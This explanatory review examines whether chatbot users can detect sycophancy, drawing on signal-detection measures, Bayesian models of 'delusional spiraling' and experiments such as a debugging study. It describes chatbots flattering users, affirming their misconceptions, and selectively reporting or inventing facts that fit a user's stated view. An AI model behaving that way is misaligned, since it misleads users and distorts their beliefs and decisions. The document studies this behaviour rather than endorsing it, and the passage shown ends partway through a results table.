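# Whether Users Can Detect Sycophancy in Chatbots

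## What sycophancy is and what counts as noticing it

In AI research, sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or praise its user more than the facts or a fair judgment warrant. The word used to imply a motive. Most of the dictionary definitions collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) describe insincere flattery of powerful people for gain. AI researchers have largely dropped the motive, which they can rarely observe, and use the word for a pattern in what chatbots write. Whether users notice this pattern, whether they mind it, and whether noticing it protects them are separate questions.

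### Agreement, praise and taking the user's side

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is using his spare money to pay off a student loan at 3 per cent before a credit card at 20 per cent, because the loan is the bigger debt. He adds that when his wife objected, he told her in front of their friends that she was hopeless with money. The chatbot replies, "You clearly think hard about your finances. Paying off the bigger debt first will save you the most, and anyone would have lost patience in your place."

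The claim about saving is false, since every pound left on the card costs more in interest than a pound left on the loan. Endorsing it is sycophantic agreement. The opening compliment is undeserved praise for the plan. The remark about his patience is social sycophancy, which protects the user's self-image. It takes his side in a quarrel, where there is no arithmetic to check. A reply could have been just as kind without any of this. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) states that politeness, warmth, empathy and genuine agreement are not sycophantic on their own, and that support counts as sycophancy only when it compromises independent judgment.

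Sycophantic agreement is the easiest of these to define. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) count a case only if the user's claim is wrong, the model repeats it, and the same model answers a neutral version of the question correctly. For example, a model shows sycophantic agreement if it agrees with a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5 but answers 6 when asked neutrally. The neutral question excludes cases where the model simply doesn't know the answer.

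Praise has no such test, because whether it is excessive depends on who receives it. "Great work" on a simple sum suits a five-year-old but not an engineer. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate how much praise a contribution warrants, given its quality and what one would expect of that person, and treat only praise beyond that amount as sycophantic. When two American schoolteachers with decades of classroom experience judged whether the praise in the same replies was excessive, their agreement was 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with the researchers averaged 0.45. A study that marks users wrong for missing excessive praise is therefore relying on labels that experienced judges only moderately agree on.

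Specialists also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3 per cent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem. The experts also rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while deference conveyed through tone or the avoidance of criticism averaged 0.21, barely above neutral. Individual experts' ratings varied considerably. Since experts on average hardly count these subtler forms as sycophancy, it would be odd to say that a user who overlooks them has failed to detect it.

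Training helps explain why chatbots behave this way. Developers ask people to compare pairs of replies, train a second program to predict which reply people will prefer, and tune the chatbot to score well on that prediction. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that if the raters lean towards replies that affirm the user, the second program's scores can have the same bias, and further tuning can amplify it. This concern became public when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

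### Why agreement alone proves nothing

If the man in the example had planned to clear the credit card first, "that will save you the most" would have been correct, and the chatbot would have been right to agree. Counts of agreement can fail to separate such cases from sycophancy. SycEval, a test of three chatbots on mathematics and medicine, found a 58.19 per cent rate of sycophantic behaviour, as summarised by Iyer (2025) in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*. But SycEval's categories include "progressive" sycophancy, where the user is right and agreement is the desired response.

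A user's opinion can also be evidence. Someone who has met her landlord and thinks he will settle knows something the chatbot does not, and sensible advisers would adjust their advice a little to reflect it. For factual claims, *Pander Score* (2026) therefore defines the problem as support that follows the user's apparent stance further than any new evidence from the user justifies.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separate the effect of hearing anyone's opinion from the added effect of hearing the user's. They ask a model for the probability of an outcome three times: with no opinion attached, with an unnamed third party predicting the outcome, and with the user predicting it. Suppose the answers are 60, 68 and 80 per cent (invented figures). The first 8-point rise is the effect of anyone's opinion. The further 12 points appear only because the opinion is the user's, so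 they measure sycophancy. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied moral disputes using pairs of accounts of the same conflict, one from each side, and counted how often a model cleared both narrators of blame.

All of these methods compare replies across conversations. A user has one conversation, which contains only her account and always includes her opinion. Genuine and sycophantic agreement may be worded identically. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer and colleagues distinguished the two almost perfectly using activity in a model's middle layers, which users cannot see.

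### Four things "detecting" can mean

The loosest test is whether people say, without being asked, that a chatbot is too agreeable. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines Reddit discussions of this kind and reports serious concern about sycophancy in about 9.46 per cent of them. Such remarks show that some users notice, but not how many, because someone may notice and never post about it. Asking users directly can include those who don't post, though in the debugging experiment of *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) half of the 24 participants still said that they had noticed no difference between the chatbots.

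More often, researchers ask for a rating. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had participants rate from 1 to 7 "how objective the AI chatbot's responses seemed". This rating, called perceived objectivity, is the most common indirect measure of noticing. Its advantage over volunteered remarks is that every participant answers. But a low score is ambiguous, because it can come from a user who noticed sycophancy or from one who thought the chatbot was biased against her.

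Classifying a transcript is a stricter test, because the answer can be right or wrong. Researchers instruct one chatbot to flatter and another to challenge, then see whether readers can tell the results apart. Rehani and colleagues gave people conversations between "A" and "B" and asked, for instance, whether B "showed excessive flattery". *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) used replies graded from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Raters distinguished supportive from excessive validation, and their trust fell once validation became excessive. However, those readers were judging material made to differ, and people reading someone else's conversation have no pride at stake.

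Finally, detecting sycophancy can mean discounting it, or giving the chatbot's approval less weight when deciding what to believe or do. This kind of detection matters most for protecting users, and it does not require them to put anything into words.

People can pass one of these tests and fail another. A user may call her chatbot a yes-man and still send the angry email it approved. Another user may ignore the chatbot's compliments without ever calling it sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues found something like the first case on average. Their 2,610 participants talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as justified. A banner warning of sycophancy and its social harms lowered participants' ratings of the chatbot's objectivity, but it did not measurably raise their willingness to apologise, make amends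 or change after the conflict (repair intent).

Noticing sycophancy is also different from minding it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites earlier work in which some people who noticed sycophancy grew sceptical, while another described the chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Ratings of satisfaction, respect and trust are therefore poor evidence of whether people noticed. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in any of these ratings between an ordinary chatbot and one instructed to be strongly sycophantic. Their participants may have missed the sycophancy, or noticed it and not minded.

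### What a study needs to show a gap

The gap between harm and awareness is the difference between how much sycophancy changes a person's outcomes and how far that person recognises it. To show this gap, a study must measure both an outcome and awareness in the same people, and compare them with people who used a less sycophantic chatbot. The outcome might be a score on a task or, in a personal conflict, repair intent (how willing a person is to repair the relationship) or self-perceived rightness (how far they believe they were in the right).

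To learn whether noticing sycophancy protects users, researchers need to measure noticing and harm in the same people. Suppose sycophancy harms 50 of every 100 users and 50 of every 100 notice it. If these figures come from separate studies, we can't tell whether the users who noticed were the ones harmed, in which case noticing didn't protect them, or the ones who escaped harm. Group averages from a single study leave some of this uncertainty, so the best evidence also shows whether the individuals who noticed did better.

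### Sensitivity and suspicion

A measure of awareness has to separate people who can tell sycophantic replies from balanced ones from people who distrust everything. Signal-detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, does this with two proportions. The hit rate is the share of sycophantic replies that a reader flags as sycophantic. The false-alarm rate is the share of balanced replies that the reader flags by mistake. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

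$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})]$$

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.6) is about 0.25 and *z*(0.4) is about −0.25. The first quantity, d-prime, measures sensitivity, which is how well the reader distinguishes the two kinds of reply. The second, the criterion, measures how readily the reader flags replies of either kind, and a negative value means the reader flags them readily.

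| Invented reader | Flags per 100 sycophantic replies | Flags per 100 balanced replies | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat discerning | 60 | 40 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Merely suspicious | 60 | 60 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Discerning, then put on guard | 80 | 63 | 0.51 | −0.59 |

The discerning reader and the suspicious reader catch the same number of sycophantic replies, so a study that showed them only sycophantic replies would score them as equals. But the suspicious reader would do as well by flagging replies at random at the same rate, so general suspicion does not count as detection. A warning can increase suspicion without improving detection. The reader put on guard now catches 20 more sycophantic replies per 100, but she also wrongly flags 23 more balanced ones per 100 and is no better at telling the two apart.

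Training can make people better at telling AI output from real material, at least with images. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports on a session that used 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, a mix that might simply have taught the analysts to answer "AI" more often. But their sensitivity rose by 0.36, while their criterion shifted by a small and statistically insignificant amount.

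The same arithmetic applies to discounting a chatbot's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) looks at cases where a person first disagreed with the AI, and counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. Someone who stops listening altogether accepts less of both. This prevents over-reliance, which is following a chatbot's advice when it is wrong or unhelpful, but leads to what MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, calls under-reliance, which is dismissing the tool even when its information is good.

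### Reading the numbers

Most of the experiments report a standardised effect size, written *d* or *g*, which is the difference between two group averages in units of standard deviation. It compares groups of people, unlike the related d-prime, which measures how well someone distinguishes two kinds of reply. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. If scores follow a bell curve, it means a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other group about 56% of the time.

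A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated so that if researchers repeated the study many times, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true value. An interval that includes zero means there may be no effect, but doesn't establish that there is none. In a preregistered study, researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

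Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered their warning-label experiment and set 0.15 as the smallest effect of interest. The banner that mentioned social harms had an effect of −0.01 on repair intent, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.09. That interval excludes a benefit of 0.15, so by the study's own threshold the label made no meaningful difference to repair intent. The result for self-perceived rightness is less clear. The estimate was −0.09, in the hoped-for direction, but the interval ran from −0.20 to +0.02, which includes both zero and benefits above 0.15. The label's effect on perceived objectivity was statistically significant but only slightly larger, at −0.11. The last two estimates are too close to show, by themselves, that the warning changed perceived objectivity but not self-perceived rightness.

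## Why agreement is hard to recognise as bias: models of belief updating

A user can miss a chatbot's sycophancy without being vain or careless. Researchers have shown this with models of an imaginary user, called an ideal Bayesian, who has no wish to be flattered and makes no errors of logic. She updates her beliefs using Bayes' rule, the formula for how far new evidence should change a probability. She can still become confident of something false, because the rule gives the right answer only if she also knows how the chatbot chose what to tell her.

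### Evidence chosen to fit the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat sycophancy as a problem of sampling. A user sees some initial data, guesses what explains it, and tells the chatbot her guess. An unbiased chatbot ignores the guess and gives her more examples drawn from the world. With enough examples, her belief settles on the true explanation, or on the closest one she has considered if she hasn't thought of the true one.

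A sycophantic chatbot instead supplies the examples one would expect to see if her guess were right. In the paper's notation, her guess is *h*\*, and the next example comes from *p*(*d* | *h*\*) instead of *p*(*d* | true process). The user doesn't know this, so she updates as she would on any independent evidence:

$$p(h \mid d_0, d_1) \propto p(d_1 \mid h)\, p(h \mid d_0)$$

Here *d*₀ is the initial data and *d*₁ the chatbot's example. The update is circular, since the chatbot produced the example by assuming that her guess was true. Batista and Griffiths prove that if users state guesses in proportion to how strongly they believe them, their average belief after the exchange is exactly what it was before:

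$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\,] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

For example, suppose 100 users each give explanation A a 60 per cent chance and explanation B a 40 per cent chance, so 60 tell the chatbot "A" and 40 tell it "B". Evidence points to A 80 per cent of the time if A is true and 20 per cent of the time if B is true, and otherwise it points to B. The chatbot generates evidence as if what each user said were true. On average, 56 users get evidence for A (48 who said A and 8 who said B) and 44 get evidence for B. By Bayes' rule, the 56 become 86 per cent sure of A, and the 44 become 73 per cent sure of B.

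The average belief in A is still 60 per cent, but every user has become more confident in one explanation or the other. These results would be the same whichever explanation was true. If B were true and the evidence had come from the world, the average belief in A would have fallen to 39 per cent.

As an individual user sees more examples chosen to fit *h*\*, her belief concentrates on *h*\*, and she experiences this as steady confirmation. Batista and Griffiths stress that this happens even if she has no confirmation bias, although real people often do. They cite research on search engines in which people typed queries that favoured their existing view, did not recognise the queries as biased, and did not correct for the bias.

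### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction with a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 task. Wason's participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triples. They mostly proposed triples that fitted their hunch, such as 8-10-12 for "increasing even numbers". These always fitted the real rule too, because it was "increasing numbers".

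In the new version the rule was "all three numbers must be even", and a chatbot running GPT-5.1-Chat supplied the triples. The 557 participants first saw 2-4-6, stated a rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. They did the same after each of two further triples. Batista and Griffiths varied how the chatbot behaved:

| Condition | Triples the chatbot supplied | Discovered the rule | Average change in confidence |
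|---|---|---|---|
| Random Sequence | Random even numbers, whatever the participant had guessed | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Rule Disconfirming | Even numbers that broke the guess, such as 2-8-14 for "increases by 2" | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Rule Confirming | Even numbers that fitted the guess, such as 8-10-12 for "increases by 2" | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default GPT | Left to the unmodified chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The fivefold difference in discovery is therefore between random even numbers (29.5 per cent) and an ordinary chatbot that nobody had told to flatter (5.9 per cent). In the Agreeable condition, the chatbot had instructions to validate participants enthusiastically but none about which triples to show, and 11.8 per cent found the rule. Discovery was no lower than with the ordinary chatbot, which suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than the tone, so a user watching for excessive compliments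 could easily miss the bias.

A participant who assumes that the chatbot picked 8-10-12 at random from the triples that obey the rule can reasonably grow more confident after seeing it. Among whole numbers up to 20, only 8 triples are even numbers rising by 2, while 1,000 are made of even numbers in any order, with repeats allowed. So 8-10-12 is 125 times as likely under the narrower rule. The participant is mistaken about how the triple was chosen, and nothing in the triple reveals that. Checking the triple wouldn't expose the mistake either, because 8-10-12 also obeys the real rule.

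Participants who saw unbiased triples probably found the session less satisfying. Their confidence fell by 57 points on average, and about 70 per cent of them still failed to find the rule. Anyone who judged the chatbots by their own apparent progress would have preferred the ones that taught them less.

The results on confidence are stronger than those on discovery. Confidence rose with the confirming chatbot and fell with the disconfirming one, a difference of about one standard deviation (*d* = 1.04). This difference also held among participants who never found the rule. Confirming triples led to fewer discoveries than disconfirming ones (8.4 against 14.1 per cent), as the preregistration predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.143). The ordinary chatbot did worse than the disconfirming one by a narrow margin, significant only on a one-sided test. It did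 much worse than random triples, with an interval from 13 to 34 percentage points for the difference, but that analysis was exploratory.

Batista and Griffiths also describe the ordinary and confirming chatbots as statistically equivalent in discovery. Their test counted any difference within 11.9 percentage points as equivalent. That margin is twice the ordinary chatbot's discovery rate, so the test could hardly have shown that the ordinary chatbot was worse. Dropout was also uneven, with 16.1 per cent of participants in the Random Sequence condition giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent with the confirming chatbot. If the most confused participants left, those who remained would look more successful than the full group.

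The task was abstract, and participants had no stake in the answer. The main measures did not include whether they thought the chatbot was biased. Their rising confidence shows that they did not discount its examples enough, but some may have had suspicions that the ratings did not capture.

### When the user suspects the chatbot

Batista and Griffiths's imaginary user has no idea that the chatbot tailors its evidence. Telling her seems the obvious remedy. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, by Kartik Chandra and colleagues at MIT and the University of Washington, compares users with and without this knowledge. "Delusional spiraling" means growing confidence in a false belief over a conversation. The paper's example is a user who wonders whether vaccines are safe, and in the model they are. Each round of conversation has four steps:

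1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are safe, she says so with a probability of 70 per cent and otherwise says the opposite.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. In an impartial round it picks at random and reports truthfully. In a sycophantic round it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, inventing the fact if necessary.
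4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The user starts undecided, 50 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, and the conversation runs for 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues count a spiral as catastrophic if she ever becomes at least 99 per cent sure. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven sycophancy rates, from 0 (always impartial) to 1 (always sycophantic).

A naive user treats every report as honest. Each one changes her odds by a factor of 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5), so she becomes 99 per cent sure of the false answer once the reports for it outnumber those against it by 12. An impartial chatbot very rarely produces such a margin. With a sycophantic one, a slight lean towards the false answer makes her state it more often, and the extra confirmation she receives strengthens the lean. Catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot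 at every sycophancy rate from 0.1 upwards, and at a rate of 1 they occurred in half of the conversations. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals than a sycophantic one.

Preventing the chatbot from inventing facts reduced the spirals but did not stop them, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to report. In the model, it chooses between two facts, and at least one of them supports the false answer 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6²). An impartial chatbot would report such a fact only 40 per cent of the time. A user who leans towards the false answer can therefore hear mostly confirmation from a chatbot that states only true facts.

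Chandra and colleagues then modelled a user who suspects the chatbot of sycophancy. This informed user knows how the chatbot picks its reply in sycophantic and non-sycophantic rounds, but not how often it is sycophantic, and she starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After each reply she revises her belief about vaccines and her estimate of the rate together. Her main clue to the rate is that the chatbot's reports tend to change sides when she does.

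On average she learns roughly how sycophantic the chatbot is. If it flatters her most of the time, she soon notices, discounts what it tells her, and stays near 50 per cent, so she avoids the false belief but doesn't learn that vaccines are safe. At sycophancy rates between 0.1 and 0.5, catastrophic spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot, and from 0.6 upwards they declined. A moderately sycophantic chatbot is often informative, so ignoring it would also be a mistake, and its bias takes longer to detect.

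When informed users talked to a chatbot that could state only true facts, spirals were more common than with an impartial chatbot at sycophancy rates of 0.2 and above. This chatbot was more dangerous for informed users than one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected truths are harder to detect statistically than invented facts.

They compare the situation to "Bayesian persuasion", a result published in 2011 by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. In a simple version, 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works, but that doesn't tell her which of the 60 incriminated defendants are innocent. She still convicts them all, because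 each has a 50 per cent chance of being guilty.

The informed user's remaining risk is small, however. PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising, points out that the chart of spiral rates for informed users runs only to 0.015, against 0.6 for naive users. Bayes' rule keeps the risk low. If the user understands the chatbot correctly, she can wrongly reach 99 per cent certainty in at most about 1 conversation in 99, averaged over all the sycophancy rates she thought possible. In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) re-ran the simulation with 50 rounds and counted only users who were deluded at the end. They made up 44.5 per cent of naive users at a sycophancy rate of 0.8, but less than 0.2 per cent of informed users at every rate.

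So the alarming figures in this work apply to users who wrongly assume that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues reply that small increases still matter at scale, quoting OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people." A fairer reading of the model is that knowing about sycophancy protects users very well if they know as much as the informed user, who knows the chatbot's exact method. A warning label could tell her far less than that. Chandra and colleagues mention two real users, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic but kept spiralling.

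Konigsberg also had each simulated user talk afterwards to someone who had never used the chatbot. These listeners ended up further from the truth than if they had talked to a user of an impartial chatbot, and informed users caused 85 to 95 per cent as much of this loss as naive ones. Konigsberg attributes this to moderate-sounding bias that listeners fail to flag, but at least part of it has a simpler explanation. An informed user who rightly dismisses a heavily sycophantic chatbot still hasn't learned what an impartial one would have taught her, so she remains undecided and has little truth to pass on.

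### Counting agreements

The informed user can detect sycophancy because she knows how often an impartial chatbot would have contradicted her. Real users seldom know this, because they often ask chatbots about things they don't understand and may never learn whether the answer was right. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted their reliance on a chatbot to its accuracy within a few rounds, but the researchers were telling them the correct answers. The researchers expected this adjustment to weaken without such feedback, which users often lack and may never get on interpersonal or political questions.

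People without feedback may use agreement itself as a sign of accuracy. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) models someone who does this completely, assuming that an adviser who agrees with her must be right. The shortcut has some logic to it. When two people answer yes-or-no questions independently, the rate at which they agree depends on how accurate each of them is:

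$$\text{Agreement} = \text{Acc}_1 \times \text{Acc}_2 + (1-\text{Acc}_1)(1-\text{Acc}_2)$$

If a user is right more often than not, a more accurate adviser will agree with her more often. But the formula for estimating an adviser's accuracy from its rate of agreement works only if the adviser reaches its answers independently of hers. Suppose a user believes she is right 95 per cent of the time, and a sycophantic chatbot agrees with her 95 per cent of the time. If she put both figures into the formula, she would conclude that the chatbot is 100 per cent accurate.

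Could she catch it by keeping count? The following illustration uses invented rates and comes from none of these studies. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with its user 95 per cent of the time, and an honest one would agree 70 per cent of the time. Each agreement is then 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, times as likely to come from the sycophant. Each disagreement is only 0.05/0.30, or one sixth, as likely to. Multiplying these ratios over a conversation gives the strength of the evidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the average contribution of one exchange with the sycophant is:

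$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.70} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.30} \approx 0.290 - 0.090 = 0.20$$

Evidence of 20 to 1 would take a user from even odds to about 95 per cent sure that the chatbot is sycophantic. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so she should expect to need 3.0/0.20, or about 15 exchanges. If an honest chatbot would have agreed 90 per cent of the time, each exchange contributes much less:

$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.90} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.10} \approx 0.0514 - 0.0347 = 0.017$$

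She would now need about 180 exchanges. One disagreement would also cancel the evidence from about 13 agreements at an honest rate of 90 per cent, compared with about 6 at a rate of 70 per cent.

| Agreement expected from an honest chatbot | User's accuracy, if the honest chatbot is right 95% of the time | Average evidence per exchange | Exchanges needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72% | 0.20 | 15 |
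| 80% | 83% | 0.094 | 32 |
| 90% | 94% | 0.017 | 180 |

The accuracy column comes from the agreement formula. Detection depends on how accurate the user believes she is. Someone who is right 72 per cent of the time but thinks she is right 94 per cent of the time will expect an honest chatbot to agree with her 90 per cent of the time. If a sycophantic chatbot agrees 95 per cent of the time, she will notice almost nothing unusual. Users who think they are usually right therefore have little evidence of sycophancy, and a chatbot that keeps telling them they are right may make the problem worse.

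In some ways, this count makes detection look easier than it is, because it assumes that the user keeps a tally, knows both agreement rates, and treats each exchange as a separate test. But it also leaves out all evidence other than agreement. A real chatbot might contradict itself or endorse something she knows to be false, and one such slip could be stronger evidence than dozens of agreements.

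### What the models leave out

Chandra and colleagues reduce belief to a single yes-or-no question. The user in their model learns about it only from the chatbot and never quits out of boredom. The model also omits features of reported cases such as spending excessive time with the chatbot and withdrawing from other people. Its sycophancy rates are only loosely tied to real systems. Chandra and colleagues take 50 to 70 per cent as a rough estimate from SycEval, whose count includes replies to users who were right.

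They argue that the ideal Bayesian sets an upper limit on how well people can resist sycophancy, so real users should do no better. This is persuasive for someone who depends entirely on the chatbot and takes its replies seriously. But a user who ignores whatever it tells her cannot spiral, however poorly she reasons, and neither can one who checks with her doctor early in the conversation.

Users' own biases and liking for flattery could also make matters worse. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add both to a mathematical model and find that beyond a critical threshold, sycophantic feedback systematically strengthens whatever the user was inclined to believe. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses real chat logs, many from users who believed their chatbot was sentient. A model in which user and chatbot influence each other fitted the logs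 significantly better than one without the chatbot's influence on the user. This supports the idea of a feedback loop, but the logs were selected because they contain delusions, so they can't show how common such loops are.

Simulations can't show that either. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes the spiral as "structurally guaranteed", which is wrong even within the model, because at most half of the simulated conversations ended that way, and hardly any did with informed users. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* more carefully calls the frequency among real people an open question. The models do show that sycophancy can mislead someone who reasons well, and that this person may have no good way to tell it is happening.

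Whether sycophantic advice usually reinforces people's initial leanings depends on how much useful information comes with the flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gave 1,500 people AI advice across 30 kinds of decision. The chatbot was measurably sycophantic, using flattering language and disproportionately offering considerations that supported each person's initial leaning. On average, its advice still moved people away from those leanings, contrary to what the vast majority of surveyed experts had predicted. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect, so the bias did influence decisions, but the information in the advice generally outweighed it.

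## Experiments with scored outcomes: debugging, factual questions and writing

When a task has a score, researchers can measure how much a sycophantic chatbot worsens users' performance and then ask the same users whether they noticed anything. *Invisible Saboteurs*, by Jessica Bo and colleagues at the universities of Toronto and Alberta, reports an experiment in which 24 undergraduates repaired faulty machine-learning code with help from a sycophantic chatbot, and a different piece of code with help from one that corrected their mistakes. They did far worse with the sycophantic chatbot, but in interviews afterwards only seven described a difference related to sycophancy.

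### A chatbot that never disagrees

A machine-learning model learns from examples to sort new cases into groups. One model in the experiment predicted whether a person had a high income, and the other predicted whether a wine was high quality. Bo and colleagues planted four faults in each program. In the income data, for instance, low earners outnumbered high earners ten to one, so the model could be right most of the time while missing most high earners. In the wine data, one measurement's values were about a million times larger than another's, which that type of model handles badly.

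The students knew the basics of machine learning, but on average they got only about three of five screening questions right. The researchers wanted people who would make mistakes for the chatbot to agree with. For example, a student might decide to rescale the numbers in the income data, which would help the wine model but not the income model, because its type is insensitive to scale. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to affirm such an idea, provide the code for it and give no hint of a better one. The student could end up with code that ran but didn't fix the problem. As in the number-rule experiment, the chatbot could mislead without telling an obvious falsehood.

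Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate language model first read the conversation, along with notes on the correct repairs, and listed the student's likely beliefs and misconceptions. The chatbot then received this list with the student's question. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to affirm the beliefs and never correct them. The other had no special instructions, but having the list made it correct mistakes more often than GPT-4.1 normally would. The experiment therefore compares an unusually agreeable chatbot with an unusually corrective one, which the researchers acknowledge may have exaggerated the effect.

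The researchers checked the chatbots on 80 questions that contained a misconception and 80 that were open-ended. Another AI model compared the replies without being told which chatbot had written them. When the question contained a misconception, it rated the sycophantic chatbot more validating 90 per cent of the time. It rated the corrective chatbot more accurate 68 per cent of the time, against 23 per cent for the sycophantic one. On open-ended questions, it found no significant difference in validation or accuracy. The two chatbots also scored about the same on general computer-science questions, so the sycophantic one was not simply less capable.

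A machine-learning specialist from outside the team judged a small sample of the same replies side by side. On open-ended questions, where the researchers wanted the chatbots to be alike, the specialist rated the sycophantic chatbot more validating 63 per cent of the time and the corrective one 3 per cent of the time. The specialist could therefore often see a difference even on these questions, but the students never saw two replies to the same question.

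Each student first wrote down what might be wrong with the code, and the researchers encouraged them to share these ideas with the chatbot. In trial runs, people who asked something like "tell me what's wrong with the code" had received much the same help from both chatbots. The students then worked with the chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes. The researchers varied the order of the chatbots and which code went with each, and did not tell the students that the chatbots behaved differently.

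### What the agreement cost

Bo and colleagues scored the repaired models with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that were correct) and recall (the share of the cases worth flagging that the model found):

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A sample of the output that students saw shows a model with a precision of 0.22 and a recall of 0.09 on new data, which gives an F1 score of 0.13. Because the two programs started from different scores, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement each student achieved:

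$$\text{Relative improvement} = \frac{F1_{\text{student}} - F1_{\text{faulty}}}{F1_{\text{repaired}} - F1_{\text{faulty}}}$$

Students scored 0 per cent if they changed nothing, 100 per cent if they matched the researchers' own repair, and below zero if they made the model worse. They averaged 49.3 per cent with the corrective chatbot and 4.8 per cent with the sycophantic one. The latter is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. The reported test implies a 95 per cent interval of about 17 to 72 percentage points for the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with 24 students. But no students worked alone or with an ordinary chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have done better without the sycophantic chatbot in either of those conditions.

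The students also rated 12 statements about the code before and after using each chatbot, from −100 (sure it is false) to 100 (sure it is true). After adjusting for initial ratings and several other factors, the researchers estimated that the sycophantic chatbot left students' beliefs 21.6 points less accurate. Only the corrective chatbot improved beliefs that had been wrong at the start, and neither chatbot significantly affected beliefs that had been right. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the chatbots, so the clearest effect was on how confident students were in the right answers.

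Logs of the sessions help explain the scores. Students brought misconceptions to both chatbots, and acted on their advice, at about the same rates. But the advice differed, and students using the sycophantic chatbot spent significantly more of their time in over-reliance, which means following wrong or irrelevant advice. One of the two people who classified the logs had run the sessions and knew how the chatbots behaved, so this finding is less independent than the F1 scores.

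One student asked the sycophantic chatbot a question based on a mistaken idea about the wine model and received code that confirmed the idea but did not address the real faults. The student spent several exchanges trying to get this code to run, and later said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot." Another student told the corrective chatbot that the income model could not be overfitting, which means learning its training examples too closely to do well on new ones. The chatbot correctly replied that the model was overfitting. The student ignored this and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability because it had insisted on a problem that the student didn't believe existed.

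### What the students noticed

After both tasks, Bo and colleagues asked each student to describe any differences between the two chatbots, without suggesting that there were any.

| Main difference the student described | Students | Counted as related to sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3 | Yes |
| Reinforcing the student's ideas | 2 | Yes |
| Lack of alternative ideas | 2 | Yes |
| Depth of explanation | 3 | No |
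| Formatting | 1 | No |
| Tone | 1 | No |
| None | 12 | No |

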